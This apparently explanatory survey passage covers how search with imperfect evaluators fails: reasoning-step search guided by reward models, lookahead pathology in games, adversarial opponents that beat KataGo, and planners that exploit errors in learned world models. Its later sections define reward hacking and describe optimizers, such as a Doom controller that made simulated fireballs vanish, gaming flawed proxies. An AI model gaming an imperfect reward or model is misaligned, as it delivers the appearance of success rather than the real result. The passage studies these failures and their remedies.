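With one solution, search helped most on moderately difficult problems, as Snell and colleagues had found in 2024. With 32 solutions, it did much worse than repeated sampling on harder problems. Unfamiliarity clearly widened this gap for the value function but hardly changed it for the process reward model.

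To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the value function, the search discarded every valid partial solution it had at some step. These failures were most common when few of the candidates were valid. Hard problems have few valid partial solutions, so a few scoring errors can eliminate them all. Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it never discards a partial solution.

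When the search randomly selected which partial solutions to keep, favoring those with higher scores, it kept a valid path more often. The gain was about 2 points on GSM8K and up to 12 points on unfamiliar problems. Finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result, instead of scoring the partial solution itself, also helped. The researchers measured these gains only at individual selection steps, so the effect on final answers is unknown.

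Repeated sampling's advantage is most useful when a proof checker or a good test suite can pick out the correct solution. Without one, the developer still has to choose among 32 solutions with an imperfect evaluator and may lose some of the advantage.

### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* rates a new step by having the language model complete the solution and scoring the result. A step's rating is the average score of all finished solutions that pass through it, which should make a single scoring error less harmful.

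*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares this method with others on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and a process reward model of the same size. Average accuracy was 72.7% for best-of-8, 71.9% for the better of two versions of beam search, and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so the language model sometimes found right answers that the reward model failed to select.

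A method that always continued the highest-scoring partial solution reached only 46.0%. The reward model's scores were less reliable earlier in a solution, which helps explain this result. The correlation between a partial solution's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Scores were also less reliable on problems unlike the reward model's training data. Monte Carlo tree search uses only the scores of finished solutions, which may be why it did better than methods that use every intermediate score.

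*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that whether Monte Carlo tree search beat best-of-n depended on the language model. With a process reward model and Qwen2.5-3B, tree search reached 71% on MATH, compared with 61% for best-of-n. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 57%, compared with 62% for best-of-n. In tests with a reward model that scored only finished answers, tree search did best with about five branches at each point and a depth of three to five steps.

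Li and colleagues think wider and deeper trees do worse because they reach more unusual answers. For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer was one the language model rarely gave. To counter this, they add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer, so that one overrated solution has less influence. A complete method based partly on this idea scored 76% on MATH with the Qwen model and 67% with the Llama model.

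Monte Carlo tree search usually counts how often it has visited each branch and gives extra weight to those with few visits. In a board game, different moves lead to different positions, but two pieces of text can express the same idea in different words. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that counting visits to separate pieces of text is a poor guide to what the search has explored. It proposes measuring coverage in the language model's internal representations instead, which improved results over strong versions of the usual method on mathematics with tools and on search tasks.

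### How errors compound

The longer a solution is, the more chances an evaluator has to discard every valid path. Suppose that at each step, a beam search that still has a valid path has a 98% chance of keeping at least one. The search will still have a valid path after 10 steps 82% of the time, but after 100 steps only 13% of the time.

Small errors can also accumulate when no single one is fatal. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to write a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. Any string without a *c* is acceptable, and each acceptable string should be equally likely. Suppose the evaluator overrates by 10% every acceptable partial string that ends in *a*. A method that chooses letters one at a time, in proportion to their estimated value, will then pick *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

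In a string of 100 letters, the average number of a's rises from 50 to 52.4, which is hard to notice because the number normally varies by about 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, it rises from 5,000 to 5,238, an increase of nearly five standard deviations. At that length, the method almost never produces a typical acceptable string, even though the evaluator was never wrong by more than 10%. Every string is still acceptable, but this kind of error distorts the mix of outputs.

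In a second example, the evaluator's estimates are one step late, so they don't help choose the current step, but they do show whether the previous one was good. A search that only moves forward can't use this information.

### Going back a step

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that can undo steps. Half the time it makes no change, which the mathematical proof requires. Otherwise, it either adds a step to the partial solution or removes the last one. The weight for adding a step is the language model's probability for that step multiplied by the estimated value of the extended solution. The weight for removing a step is the estimated value of the current partial solution.

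Suppose the evaluator gives the current partial solution a 60% chance of success, and there are two equally likely next steps with estimated chances of 50% and 70%. Multiplying each estimate by the step's probability of one half gives forward weights of 0.25 and 0.35. The backward weight is 0.6, so the search is equally likely to go forward or back. If the next steps instead have estimated chances of only 5% and 15%, the forward weights fall to 0.025 and 0.075, and the search goes back 86% of the time. The low estimates for the next steps suggest that the 60% estimate was too high.

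An overestimate makes the search enter a partial solution more often, but it raises the weight for leaving by the same factor, so the two effects cancel in the long run. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate for a partial solution is within a fixed factor of the true value, and finished solutions can be checked exactly, VGB eventually produces finished solutions in the right proportions, however long they are. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) later showed that VGB is a special case of a broader model of searches that can rewind.

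To achieve this guarantee, VGB needs a number of moves that grows at least with the square of the solution's length, so a 100-step solution could take on the order of 10,000 moves instead of 100. Backtracking also can't recover a valid step if the evaluator gives it a value of zero, because the search never enters it. And if the evaluator overrates wrong answers even when they are finished, VGB will return too many of them.

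The experiments used small tasks, such as completing strings of balanced brackets and writing tests for a short Python function. On the bracket task, no competing method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. On the Python task, VGB produced a more accurate mix of test lengths than the forward-only method, but the two were about equal on the mix of test types. To save time, the researchers stopped each search at its first complete solution, a shortcut the guarantee does not cover. These results don't show whether backtracking would help with long mathematical arguments.

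*SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software-engineering agents, backtracks only after a complete attempt has failed. The model that made the attempt then analyzes the failure and suggests earlier points from which to try again. Success only has to seem possible from these points, so the model doesn't have to identify the first mistake. The method doesn't need a score for unfinished work, but it has to finish a bad attempt before using it to guide the next one.

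## Looking ahead in games

Chess and Go programs also score unfinished games using value functions that are often wrong, yet more search usually makes them stronger. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) calls deeper search a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the Go program KataGo plays about as well without search as one of Europe's top 100 players. The paper estimates that with 4,096 *visits* per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Each visit adds about one position to the search.

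Search works better in games than over reasoning steps partly because the rules are exact, so the program can always compute which position follows from a move. Some lines of play also reach the end of the game, where the actual result replaces the estimate. And the program examines the opponent's replies, which expose moves that only look good. For example, taking a pawn with the queen may score well until the search goes one move further and finds that the opponent can capture the queen.

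### How an opponent's replies filter out errors

*Minimax search*, the classic method in chess, assumes that each player picks their own best move. It scores each position by how good it is for the program, so it takes the highest score among the options on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

Suppose the value function rates every position as won or lost, and rates a lost position as won 10% of the time. The program must choose between two moves that both lead to lost positions. At least one of them looks won unless the value function rates both correctly, so the chance of a false win is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. One move earlier, the opponent chooses between two situations like this one, and will pick one that looks lost for the program if there is one. The earlier position therefore looks won only if both situations do, and the chance of that is 0.19², or about 4%.

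Errors in the other direction become more common. If a won position looks lost 10% of the time, a position where the opponent chooses between two won positions looks lost 19% of the time, because the opponent takes any option that looks bad for the program. Each player's choices amplify the errors that make positions look better for that player and reduce the others.

When a planner has no opponent, nothing reduces its false wins. If it makes two-way choices at four levels, it compares 16 outcomes. Even if all 16 are failures, at least one looks like a success 81% of the time. If an opponent chooses at every second level, this drops to 0.5%. Searches over reasoning steps have no opponent either, so each round of selection can add to the overestimates.

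### When looking further ahead makes play worse

The 4% figure assumes that the errors are independent and that both of the opponent's moves leave the program lost. In many positions, only one does. Suppose a player who can win always has exactly one move that keeps the win, and the value function is wrong 10% of the time in each direction.

When the program chooses, false wins rise to 19%, as before. A won position looks lost only if its one good move and its bad move both look bad, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. One level up, the opponent chooses. A false win then requires the opponent's one good move to look bad for the opponent and the other move to be rated correctly, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.91, or about 17%. A false loss occurs if either of two won positions looks lost, which has a probability of 1 − 0.91², also about 17%. Both error rates are now higher than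 the original 10%.

The last column below shows how often the program would pick the winning move over a losing one, guessing when the two look the same:

| Search | False wins | False losses | Right choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value function applied right after the move | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Two moves further | 17% | 17% | 83% |
| Four moves further | 27% | 26% | 73% |

This effect, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, is called *lookahead pathology*. Researchers came across it around 1980 while trying to explain why minimax works so well. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), Dana Nau and Don Beal found that minimax could amplify the value function's errors instead of reducing them. Much of the early work, including Judea Pearl's, used an artificial game in which players take turns splitting a board and keeping one piece, until a single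 square decides the winner. The squares are independent, so knowing one part of the board doesn't help predict another.

Real games seldom behave this way. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) studied which combinations of factors matter most. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, pathology was worst in games with many possible moves, little similarity between nearby positions and a value function with few distinct scores.

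When a position has more moves, an error is more likely to decide which score minimax selects. Nau proved in the 1980s that, for value functions with certain properties, pathology appears in any game tree if every position has enough moves. Similarity helps because a large advantage usually lasts. A chess player who is a queen ahead will still be ahead after most of the opponent's replies, so the forgiving calculation applies. The number of distinct scores matters because each level of minimax removes some of the highest and lowest scores. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) explains that if there are few scores at the start, only two remain after several levels, and two-valued models tend to be pathological. Kaluza (2007), in *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, varied all three factors together and found effects in the same directions.

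Nau and colleagues found pathological situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. Inon Zuckerman and colleagues later argued that every game that both players can win should have some pathological sections, and they modified minimax to search less deeply there.

According to *Thinking Too Much*, pathology in minimax is mainly theoretical, but in pathfinding, where there is no opponent, it affects working programs. Researchers disagree about how to prevent it. One analysis of small artificial search trees found that estimates which never exceed the true distance to the goal prevent pathology, while experiments on the 8-puzzle found that pessimistic estimates, which overestimate that distance, prevent it.

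### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs mostly use Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo's famous move 37. It averages the scores below a move instead of taking the highest or lowest, so results about minimax do not automatically apply. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested it on artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*, the chance that each alternative to one correct move throws away a win. The rate ranges from 0, where no move can spoil a won position, to 1, where every alternative does.

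They generated 500 games, each 50 moves deep, for each combination of settings, and gave the search between 10 and 100,000 rounds to choose the first move. To make the value function realistic, they drew its scores from those that Stockfish, a strong chess program, gives to won and lost positions. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches made worse choices under every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and the search spread its visits widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Minimax was also pathological in these games at critical rates of 0.7 and above. The scores took many distinct values, so pathology doesn't require a coarse value function.

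Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that at a critical rate of 1, a search that spreads its visits widely enough will show pathology even if it scores every position correctly. Suppose each position has two moves. Right after a winning move, 100% of the positions are won, and right after a losing move, none are. Two moves further down, the shares are 50% and 25%, and after another two they are about 38% and 31%. As an evenly spread search grows, most of its positions lie at the deepest levels, so the averages for the two moves become hard to tell apart. The search fails because it averages over moves that good players would never choose.

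To see whether critical rates are this high in real games, the researchers sampled chess positions and used deep Stockfish searches in place of the true results. About 40% to 50% of the positions had critical rates above 0.9. This doesn't show that chess is pathological, because the rate varies between positions and clusters near 0 or 1 later in the game. The artificial games also gave each position an independent error, whereas similar chess positions tend to get similar scores. The researchers leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications.

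### Search with learned values in Atari games

In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) observed a clear decline in video games, where no opponent picks the worst outcome for the planner. They started with publicly available agents that already played Atari games at a superhuman level, each with a network that estimated the future reward of every action. They added a search that tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, summed the rewards along the way, and used the network to estimate the rewards that would follow. An exact emulator supplied the rewards and the next screens during the search, so errors in learned dynamics could not have caused the decline.

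In several games, the search lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play. The drop was worst when the search looked only one step ahead.

An example from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, shows what went wrong. The ball was dropping and the paddle needed to go left, which was also the action the network rated highest. When the search looked one step ahead, the position after moving left correctly got a low value, because the agent was still close to losing. The positions after other actions got higher values, but the agent had rarely visited them in training and the estimates were wrong. The search therefore moved the paddle right. The one-step search agreed with the original agent on only 18% of screens in Breakout and about 2% in Frostbite, which has 18 possible actions.

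Hallak and colleagues treat each estimate as the true value plus a normal error, with larger errors for sequences that begin with an action the agent would not normally choose. When the search picks the highest estimate, the noisier group gets the larger boost. (Dalal and colleagues later used the same reasoning to derive their limit on beam search.) The correction subtracts the expected difference from the unfamiliar sequences:

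penalty = γ^d × [√(log A) × (δe√d − δo√(d − 1)) − (δe − δo)/√8].

Here A is the number of actions, d is the depth, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. δo is the error for the agent's usual action, and δe is the average error over the other actions. Both measure how much the estimate changes after one step of lookahead. If δo = 1, δe = 2 and d = 2, the penalty before discounting is about 1.8 points with 4 actions and 2.8 points with 18.

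With this correction, scores rose with search depth in all the games tested. At depth four, many scores were more than double the original agent's, and the BeamRider score was about five times as high. In Asteroids, the uncorrected search did as well as the corrected one. The researchers tried several values for the constant that multiplies the penalty, so some of the improvement may come from tuning.

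Deeper search helps once the penalty is in place because actual rewards make up more of each total. Training with search also removes much of the problem, since the network then learns from the positions the search reaches. When the researchers trained simpler agents from scratch for two days, using uncorrected search to choose actions, the average score in Asteroids was 2,093 at depth one and 17,929 at depth four. Scores did not always rise with depth, and in Video Pinball depth four did worse than depth three.

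### Opponents that exploit a Go program

KataGo also learns from games in which it searches, so its value network is trained on the kinds of positions that its searches normally reach. Wang and colleagues trained opponents, called *adversaries*, to lead KataGo into other kinds of positions. An adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's parameters.

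The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules used, KataGo got no points for areas where the adversary had left stray stones. After KataGo's last move, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won 1.2% of the games. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, and the attack stopped working at 32 or more. Even a tiny search could reach the end of the game because it was only two passes away.

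The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary. It lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won every test game against KataGo without search, 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at 10 million, with 50 games played at each of the last two settings. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits and lost to human amateurs, so it was not winning through better general play. An expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

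More search corrected some of the mistakes. The expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of these positions at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. But training the adversary against deeper searches produced traps that were harder to find. On average, the decisive mistake came 6.4 moves before the capture in the earlier games, and 8.4 moves before it when the fully trained adversary beat KataGo at 10 million visits. In five positions from games lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

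The two-level example suggests why the opponent's replies gave so little protection. An opponent reduces false wins by choosing a position that the value function correctly rates as lost for the program. If the network overrates nearly every position that contains a ring, the opponent may have no such position to choose. KataGo also uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, so the simulated opponent misjudges the same positions. To correct the error, the search has to reach positions where the capture is obvious, but the network's scores do little to guide it there.

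### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against later versions. They also tested two other defenses. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network.

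The table shows how often ring attacks won at two search budgets. The second column gives the adversary's training compute as a share of its target's.

| Target | Adversary's training | Win rate, 4,096 visits | Win rate, 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10% | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |
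| Vision transformer | 467% | – | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder but did not stop them. The adversary that attacked the vision transformer needed more computation than its target only because the target had so little training. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the target still reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. Since this new type of network had the same weakness, they suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents with the same flaws.

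Search was more useful against some of the new attacks. A new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version of KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary used a trick unrelated to rings, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it also did worse as KataGo searched more.

Training against any one fixed attack took little computation. Finding enough different attacks to train on was harder, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computation as learning to beat them. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose developing faster ways to find attacks, along with training methods that expose a program to a wider range of opponents.

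## Planning inside a learned world model

A Go program or an Atari emulator can compute exactly what follows from an action, so only the estimates of later value can be wrong. A robot or a chemical plant rarely has an exact simulator. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues point out in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) that even a rough simulator can be very expensive to build, and that real equipment changes as parts fail and materials age. The usual alternative is to train a world model on recorded behavior and search inside it. A plan can then look good because the model wrongly predicts the plan's results.

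### The cross-entropy method

Suppose a robot arm has a camera image of a cube and a second image that shows where the cube should be. An encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the world model predicts how the list will change after each action. The *predicted cost* of a plan is the distance between the predicted final list and the list for the goal image. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) looks for a plan with a low predicted cost:

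1. Draw many action sequences from a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread for each action.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads, and compute its cost.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest costs.
4. Change the means and spreads to match the sequences kept.
5. Repeat, then return the final means as the plan.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) test planners in which CEM draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and keeps the best 30 each time.

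If the plan is a single push and the ideal force is 5, the first round might draw forces with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The best tenth have a mean of about 4.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.8. After the second round, the mean is almost exactly 5.

This narrowing makes CEM efficient, but it also gives the model's errors more influence over which plans CEM selects. In the first rounds, the candidates differ greatly in true cost, so the ones with low predicted costs are mostly good. If true costs have a standard deviation of 3 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, on average about 90% of a difference in predicted cost reflects a difference in true cost. Once the search has narrowed the standard deviation of true costs to 0.5, that share falls to 20%, if the errors vary as much as before. From then on, CEM mostly selects plans whose costs the model underestimates.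 Tian and colleagues measured this share on one navigation task and found that it fell from 85% in round 10 to 44% in round 20.

Other planners follow the slope of the predicted cost instead of drawing samples. Boney and colleagues warn that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model. They used this gradient-based method to plan valve settings that would raise a simulated chemical reactor's production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The plan changed the valves abruptly, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals.

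### A policy that put out fireballs

A search inside a world model can also look for a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in every situation. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) tried this with a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the player scores a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers trained a world model on recordings of random play. An evolutionary search then tuned a small controller that played only inside the model.

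In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some simulated games. When a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. These moves don't work in the real game. The controller could also read the world model's internal memory, which made it easier to find ways to manipulate the predictions.

To discourage this, Ha and Schmidhuber added noise. Their world model gives probabilities for many possible next frames, and raising its *temperature* makes the unlikely ones more common. A trick that needs an exact series of wrong predictions then works less often. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

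| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the first two controllers had learned nothing useful. But they are not the best examples of exploitation. *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, explains that at a temperature of 0.10 the model's monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does. A controller can then get a nearly perfect score without finding any trick.

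At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the noisy model, and its real-game score was well above the 750 points that count as solving the task. More noise made the model too hard to learn from. This remedy still requires some access to the real game, because the best temperature could be identified only by playing it.

### Plans that succeed only in the model

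Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed, and *genuine* if it does reach the goal. They tested three publicly released world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, on simulated tasks such as steering through a door between two rooms (Wall and TwoRoom) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). They executed the current plan after every round, not just the final plan.

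On the Wall task with DINO-WM, CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell by a factor of at least 30 during the first 30 rounds.

The *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that the final plan fails to solve, out of those solved by the plan from at least one round. The table shows this rate for all 13 tested combinations, along with the final plan's success with and without the proposed repair. MPPI, the second planner, averages all its candidates, giving more weight to those with lower predicted costs.

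| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success | Success with repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
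| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The adversarial rate overstates the damage from a longer search. With CEM and DINO-WM on Wall, 122 of the 148 problems were solved in at least one round, but no single round solved more than about 83, so many plans must have switched between success and failure. The final round solved 58, about 25 fewer than the best round, but the adversarial rate counts all 64 problems that were solved in an earlier round and not in the final one.

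The result also helps settle a disagreement about CEM. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that gradient-based planning exploited DINO-WM's errors, while CEM showed almost no gap between predicted and true cost. They measured that gap on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found no adversarial plans. CEM was not as robust on Wall, even with the same world model.

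Much of the trouble on Wall came from faulty data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, and CEM exploited the contradiction with actions that were too large. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose from 39% to 82%. They did not trace the cause on the other tasks.

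The world model's predictions were little help in detecting the failures. When a successful plan was compared with a failed one, the successful plan had the lower predicted cost only 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube. Measures of how unusual the predicted states were told the two apart at most 63% of the time. This is unsurprising, because the search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked like the goal. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall to 52%, but slightly lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, the plans mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

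### The round-trip check

The proposed repair tests whether a plan agrees with its own prediction. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and infers what the robot must have done to get from one to the other. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the planner adds a penalty:

adjusted cost = predicted cost + λ × average squared mismatch.

These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same state. Moving right by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units ends in the same place as moving right by 3, 0, 2, 0 and 0. The network therefore infers only the sum. It should infer 5 in either case, and a plan whose actions add up to 9 would get a penalty. Inferring each action separately gave a 64% success rate on Wall, compared with 76% for inferring the sum.

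The penalty only has to be larger for adversarial plans than for genuine ones, by enough to outweigh the world model's error in favor of the adversarial plans. The network trains in 15 minutes or less, and the check adds at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where the researchers measured it.

The check improved all seven planners with adversarial rates above 10%, five of them by a statistically significant amount. None of the other six improved significantly, and five did worse, some only slightly, so Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate before using the check. A longer search can also make the check less effective. On Wall, the success rate with the check fell from 76% after 30 rounds to 65% after 60, though on Cube it rose from 79% to 82%.

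### Reversed preferences

These experiments show that some planners exploit some world models. A separate line of theory asks whether any imperfect model can be free of exploitable errors. It starts from a formal definition of reward hacking by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

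J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

Suppose a cleaning robot should earn one point for each room it cleans out of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the correct preference. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom never reverses a preference, as long as the robot can't partly clean a room.

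That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 points under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomized policies are available, any two reward functions avoid such reversals only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

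*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same definition to world models. Here the reward is correct, but the predicted consequences are wrong. A model is *exploitable* if it ranks one policy above another whose real value is higher. Every such case can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but some cases of reward hacking can't be rewritten as exploitation of a world model.

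The main theorem covers any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction around at least one policy. Such a set contains a reversal unless the model ranks all policies correctly, or either the predicted or the real values are the same for every policy. The proof compares how the predicted and real values change as a policy is adjusted. Suppose a policy has two settings, x and y, each between 0 and 1. The model values it at 2x + y, but its real value is x + 2y. Raising x by 0.1 and lowering y by 0.1 produces a reversal, because the predicted value rises by 0.1 while the real value falls by 0.1. A small adjustment of this kind exists wherever the two values rise fastest in different directions. If those directions agree throughout the region, the two rankings must be identical. The result holds even if the set includes only nearly optimal policies.

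A planner may never encounter the reversal, or may lose little from it. In the example with x and y, a planner that maximizes 2x + y sets both to 1, which is also the best policy in reality. But if x and y had to add up to 1, it would choose x = 1 and get a real value of 1 instead of 2. The theorem does not distinguish between these situations. It applies to practically every learned model, yet CEM with DINO-WM kept all 50 of the PointMaze problems it had solved.

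Skalse and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a useful proxy without reversals always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such guarantee for world models and concludes that exploitation persists in finite sets. That conclusion is stronger than its counterexample supports, because every possible world model in the example ranks the three available policies in the same order, which leaves nothing to exploit.

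### A safe planning horizon

A more practical question is how large a reversal can be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore allows a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if the model prefers one policy by more than ε while the other is really better by more than ε. The model's error δ is the most by which it can misjudge the probability of any set of next states, after any action in any state. If each step multiplies the weight of later rewards by γ, the *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps when γ = 0.9. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal beyond the tolerance is possible if the effective horizon is at most

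H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is (2 + √400)/2, or 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times as accurate, with δ = 0.0001, extends H to 101 steps. The safe horizon grows roughly with the square root of accuracy because a longer plan leaves more time for an error to do harm and also includes more future reward that an error could reduce.

The proof includes a case that reaches the limit exactly. In it, a machine earns one point per step while it runs. One button is safe, and each press of the other has a 1% chance of breaking the machine permanently. The world model swaps the two buttons. With an effective horizon of 11, the safe button is worth 11 points and the risky one 10, so a planner that trusts the model loses 1 point. With a horizon of 101, it loses 50.5 points out of 101.

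Most errors are less harmful than this. In two small examples with an effective horizon of 10, the formula allows reversals of up to about 8.8 and 8.5 points, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. The formula is also hard to apply because δ depends on the worst prediction. If a model always predicts one exact next state and is even slightly wrong once, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. The theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it does not apply directly to a robot with continuous movements.

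### Retraining the world model

One remedy is to carry out the planner's proposals, record what actually happens and train the model on the results. Boney and colleagues describe this as the standard loop in planning with learned models, with retraining after every episode. The new data include the situations that the model's errors led the planner into.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on gradient-based planning with DINO-WM, using a simulator to find the true outcomes. They also tried *adversarial training*, which makes small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the prediction error as much as possible, and trains the model to predict the correct next state anyway. Success rates were:

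| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's proposals | Adversarial training | CEM, original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Retraining on the proposals helped on only one of the three tasks. Adversarial training helped on all three and didn't require a simulator. Agrawal and colleagues think it helps because it smooths the predicted cost, which removes many false low points where a gradient-based planner can get stuck. More data from the right situations may not smooth the cost. Correcting bad data can still be very effective, as the relabeled Wall positions showed.

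### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

The planner can also penalize plans that the model is unlikely to predict well, much as pessimistic methods discount doubtful reward scores. Boney and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from recorded sequences of states and actions. It changes familiar sequences little and unfamiliar ones a lot, so the size of the change is the penalty.

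On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the penalty raised CEM's average score from 10,955 to 12,967. Scores varied by about 3,000, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The benefit to gradient-based planning was much clearer, since it failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. On Cartpole, a simple balancing task, the planner did not exploit the model even without the penalty, and adding it made no noticeable difference.

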